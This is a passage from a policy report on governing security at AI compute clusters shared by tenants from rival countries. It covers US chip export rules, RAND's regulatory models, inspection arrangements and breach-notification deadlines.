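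In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule extended licensing to the whole world. BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the new requirements, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the required notice to Congress, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). One of the lapsed requirements was to keep model weights apart from other companies' data. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews licences for some chips, which opened a narrow route for sales to China. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the 2023 rule on Chinese parent companies still applied.

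Those rules covered the chips, so a Chinese company could still rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. In mid-November 2026 BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule meant to close that route. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has dealt with comments. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) predicts significantly more scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. The table covers both this rule and the earlier ones, and is based mainly on Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

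| Buyer, place or use | Licence for the restricted AI chips |
|---|---|
| Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Needed wherever they are |
| Data centres that provide "significant" computing power to such companies | Needed since 19 November 2026 |
| Countries in three groups that BIS treats as security concerns, including Saudi Arabia | Needed |
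| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Needed since 19 November 2026, except for qualifying American-owned companies, whose suppliers must report |
| United Arab Emirates | Needed, except for government agencies and listed companies |
| Most other countries, such as Norway | Not needed on grounds of destination alone |

The outcome at Glomfjord depends on whether ByteDance's 2,304 chips count as significant. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by the research firm of that name, gives 17 February 2027 as the deadline for getting a licence or cutting off access. If the rule covers the contract and BIS refuses a licence, Nscale will lose the tenant that brought in most of its 2025 revenue, and neither Norway nor Britain will have taken part in the decision.

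SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. It expects Chinese developers to train more at home and run finished models abroad. If so, the rule may do more than any security standard to reduce the number of training clusters that American and Chinese companies share, by removing the Chinese tenants. The rule does not protect the remaining tenants, who may also have reason to spy on each other.

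### Conditions on the Gulf projects

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the Abu Dhabi campus began in May 2025 under an agreement between governments, the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership", with G42 leading a consortium of American partners. The two governments announced that they would control access and reserve the computing power for American cloud companies and approved providers. That November the department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements, which it described only in outline.

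In July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) changed the conditions for the Emirates. Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies may receive advanced chips without a licence. The American companies, which include OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, may also use their subsidiaries. Approval does not cover Emirati state-owned companies or government contractors, and anyone else can apply for it. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

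Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, links the decision to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and by then they must become American companies or apply again. Becoming American would put G42 more firmly under American law, but Emirati police and courts would keep their powers at the building.

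Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports a different worry among critics, that Beijing could end up renting the Emirati computing power. The November rule seems to address much of this, since the July approval leaves in place the separate controls on how buyers use the chips. G42 would then need a licence to rent significant capacity to a Chinese company.

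Both rules govern who gets the chips. The July rule does not require one customer's work to be kept separate from another's. Its only sentence on inspection states that BIS keeps an export control officer in the country and works with the Emirati authorities. Such an officer can count servers and look for missing ones, but would need a different kind of access to find out whether one tenant can read another's storage. The governments may have set more detailed conditions in unpublished agreements, but other tenants could not rely on those.

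Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment as the Emirates in July, so exports to Humain still need licences. xAI announced in November 2025 that it would use a 500-megawatt Saudi site. The stricter regime gives officials a better tool for security, because they can write conditions for a particular site into a licence. BIS expects the Emirati change to save about 50 applications a year, which would also give officials about 50 fewer chances to set such conditions.

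Attestation does not show where a machine is. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would help by requiring a way to verify the location of exported chips.

### RAND's four models under several governments

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched four ways to govern AI developers, each designed for one country. The last column of the table applies these four to a cluster under several governments, which goes beyond RAND's analysis.

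| Model | How it works | Security RAND expects | With several governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress passes a law, and an agency inspects and fines | High | Each government may pass its own law, and their orders can conflict |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers who sell to the government must pass an assessment | Medium | Works across borders, but only for sellers |
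| Industry certification | A consortium writes standards and lists those who pass an audit | Medium to low | Easiest to extend, hardest to enforce |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their measures; agencies offer intelligence, testing and vetting | Low | The help comes from one tenant's government |

The first model sorts developers by the computation they use in training. RAND's illustrative top tier starts at 10²⁶ operations and requires regular audits, tests by government hackers and a plan for resisting attacks by states. Developers that use fewer than 10²³ operations certify themselves. These thresholds would quickly become outdated. If the computation needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, an AI model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched within a year by one that is just as dangerous but falls below the top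 tier.

Under this model the duties also fall on the developer, though the operator of a shared cluster controls much of its security. Tenants in three tiers would depend on one management layer, which would have to meet the strictest of the three standards. RAND suggests that the National Security Agency could carry out the tests, but no Chinese tenant would accept that, and a European one might hesitate.

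The penalties fit a single company better than a shared site. RAND's example fines for moderate violations run from $100,000 to $500,000, less than the value the first Abu Dhabi gigawatt would lose in an hour of sitting idle. Fines for critical violations start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the violation continues. An order to suspend operations would cost far more, about $16 million a day, but suspending the operator would also punish tenants who did nothing wrong. A suspension should therefore cover only the offending company's area unless the management layer itself is unsafe.

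The government needs no power over a site to require authorisation for federal use, because it sets the conditions as a customer. The first of RAND's three grades covers SL1 to SL3, the second SL4 and the third SL5. This kind of authorisation would also close a gap for models trained abroad. American agencies can use commercial models through approved clouds, but Mitch and colleagues note that not all of the approval's controls apply where the models were developed. A developer could thus train a model beside a rival's machines abroad and sell it to an agency through a thoroughly inspected American cloud. Allied governments could set similar conditions and accept each other's assessments.

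An industry consortium could admit companies and operators from any country, and its neutral dispute panel would help when tenants distrust each other. RAND doubts that reputation is enough to make members comply, and its two industry-led examples, in electricity and card payments, both rely on powers that come from governments. The electricity example is still the best precedent for an allied cluster. NERC writes reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada, and authorities in each country enforce them under their own law. Rival states are unlikely to copy this, but their companies could require the certificate in their contracts and leave if the operator lost it.

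The fourth model is the hardest to adapt to a multinational cluster because it consists largely of one government's intelligence, testers and personnel checks, which a foreign tenant would not want near its machines.

### Who may inspect

Some independent check is necessary because companies tend to overstate their security when they assess it themselves. RAND gives two examples. When the US health department began auditing a sample of medical organisations that had assessed themselves, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own compliance until audits in 2019 found missing two-factor authentication and poor handling of known flaws. It now requires outside assessments for many contracts. Nothing suggests that the operators of AI clusters are more candid, and SemiAnalysis's tests of rented clusters found many weaknesses that a competent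 inspector would have caught.

A thorough inspector learns a site's weaknesses, which a spy would also want to know. Governments have long dealt with this problem when certifying security products. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, around thirty countries accept each other's certificates, but since 2014 they have generally done so only for lower levels of assurance. A smaller group of European states accepts each other's certificates at higher levels. China belongs to neither group. Governments stop trusting each other's certificates at about the level of assurance needed against state attackers, and there is little reason to expect them to trust each other more over AI clusters.

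A single auditor for everything is therefore realistic only for allies. On a mixed site, it would be better for each tenant to choose who inspects its own servers and storage, and for one firm that all the tenants accept to inspect the building, the shared network and the management layer. Tenants could also have the right to object to particular inspectors without refusing inspection altogether, as states can with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

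The tenants should pay for the shared audit jointly, because an auditor whom the operator hires and can replace has a reason to be lenient. All tenants should receive the findings on common systems at the same time, with a date for the repair. If the operator showed the findings first to the tenant from its own country, that tenant's government would have a list of weaknesses to use against the others.

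An inspection firm that examines the site for two weeks a year sees about 4 percent of the days, and the operator knows which ones. Tenants can supplement the annual inspection with attestation evidence, copies of administrators' logs and unannounced tests of the outbound limit, none of which requires trusting an inspector.

### Who hears of a breach, and when

Most reporting rules concern what a company tells its regulator.

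| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Cloud or data-centre company to the national authority | Early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours, a final one within a month |
| Code of practice under the AI Act | Developer to the EU's AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights |
| RAND's model law | Developer to a US agency | 72 hours after discovery |

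These deadlines are reasonable for a regulator but far too slow for a tenant. An intruder can copy two terabytes of weights over a 1-gigabit link in 4.4 hours, so even the 24-hour warning would come after the theft. If an outbound limit stretched the copying to 185 days, the intruder would have less than 2 percent of the file after 72 hours. How quickly the operator must warn its tenants depends on how fast data can leave the site, so a contract should set the two together.

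Responsibility is unclear as well. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting in May that drew more than 400 participants. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term American agencies now use for AI.) NIST plans to clarify the duties of model developers, deployers and users, but its list of further work does not mention the companies that operate the machines, which on a shared cluster would often be the first to notice an intrusion.

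A sensible contract would have the operator warn all tenants within an hour of suspecting an intrusion into the management layer, without waiting for confirmation. Some warnings will be false, but pausing a training run for an afternoon does a tenant much less harm than having its model stolen. If an intrusion is confined to one tenant's area, the operator should give that tenant the details and tell the others only which kind of system the intruder reached and what they should check, because fuller disclosure would show competitors that the victim's defences had failed.

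The hardest case is an intruder who appears to work for another tenant's government. Notifying every tenant would warn the attacker, while leaving one out would amount to accusing it. The parties could agree in advance on an outside reviewer who may allow the operator to delay a single tenant's notice for a few days. Governments will also want to be told, and some may order the operator to keep the intrusion secret. A contract cannot override such an order, but it can require the operator to send regular notices that everything is normal, so that tenants would suspect a problem if the notices stopped. In most countries, it is uncertain whether a court would accept this arrangement.

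### Should the rules be strict and mandatory?

The argument for mandatory requirements starts from the weak incentives that Nevo described. RAND's case studies also suggest that firms in a competitive industry may underinvest in security when they expect their rivals to do the same. Sharing a site adds another reason, because a tenant that pays for better protection may still lose its model through a careless neighbour or an operator that saves money on patches, and it cannot order either of them to do better. Only a site-wide rule solves that problem.

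Opponents point first to cost. RAND reports that many businesses with fewer than 50 employees regard security rules as a serious barrier to defence contracts, and strict rules on a shared cluster would probably drive out the start-ups and universities that gain most from sharing. Another danger is writing rules before anyone knows what works. Mitch and colleagues warn that companies may adopt a "checklist mentality" and do only the minimum on the list, and that agencies may lack the expertise to keep the list up to date. These are good reasons to apply strict rules only to the part of a site that holds valuable models, but they are weaker arguments against basic rules, such as clearing memory between tenants and installing critical patches, which cost very little to follow.

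Sovereignty is the more serious objection. Norway had no say in the American rule that may end a contract on its soil, and the Emirates would not let a foreign regulator close a plant that had cost them $30 billion. A host with strict rules might also lose projects to a neighbour with laxer ones. Washington could prevent this by writing security conditions, including separation between tenants, into its chip licences, because they would apply however lenient the host was. Instead, it has mostly used its control over chips to choose customers. The conditions would also apply only to sites with American chips, and would strengthen the belief in Beijing and some European capitals that depending on those chips is a risk.

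A host country's law can probably require no more than SL3, for the same reason that rival tenants are unlikely to agree on anything higher. A government that names China as the adversary can hardly offer equal protection to a Chinese company in the next data hall. Requirements above SL3 would have to come from the tenant's own contract or from a home government that regulates its developers wherever they train, as the European Union has begun to do.
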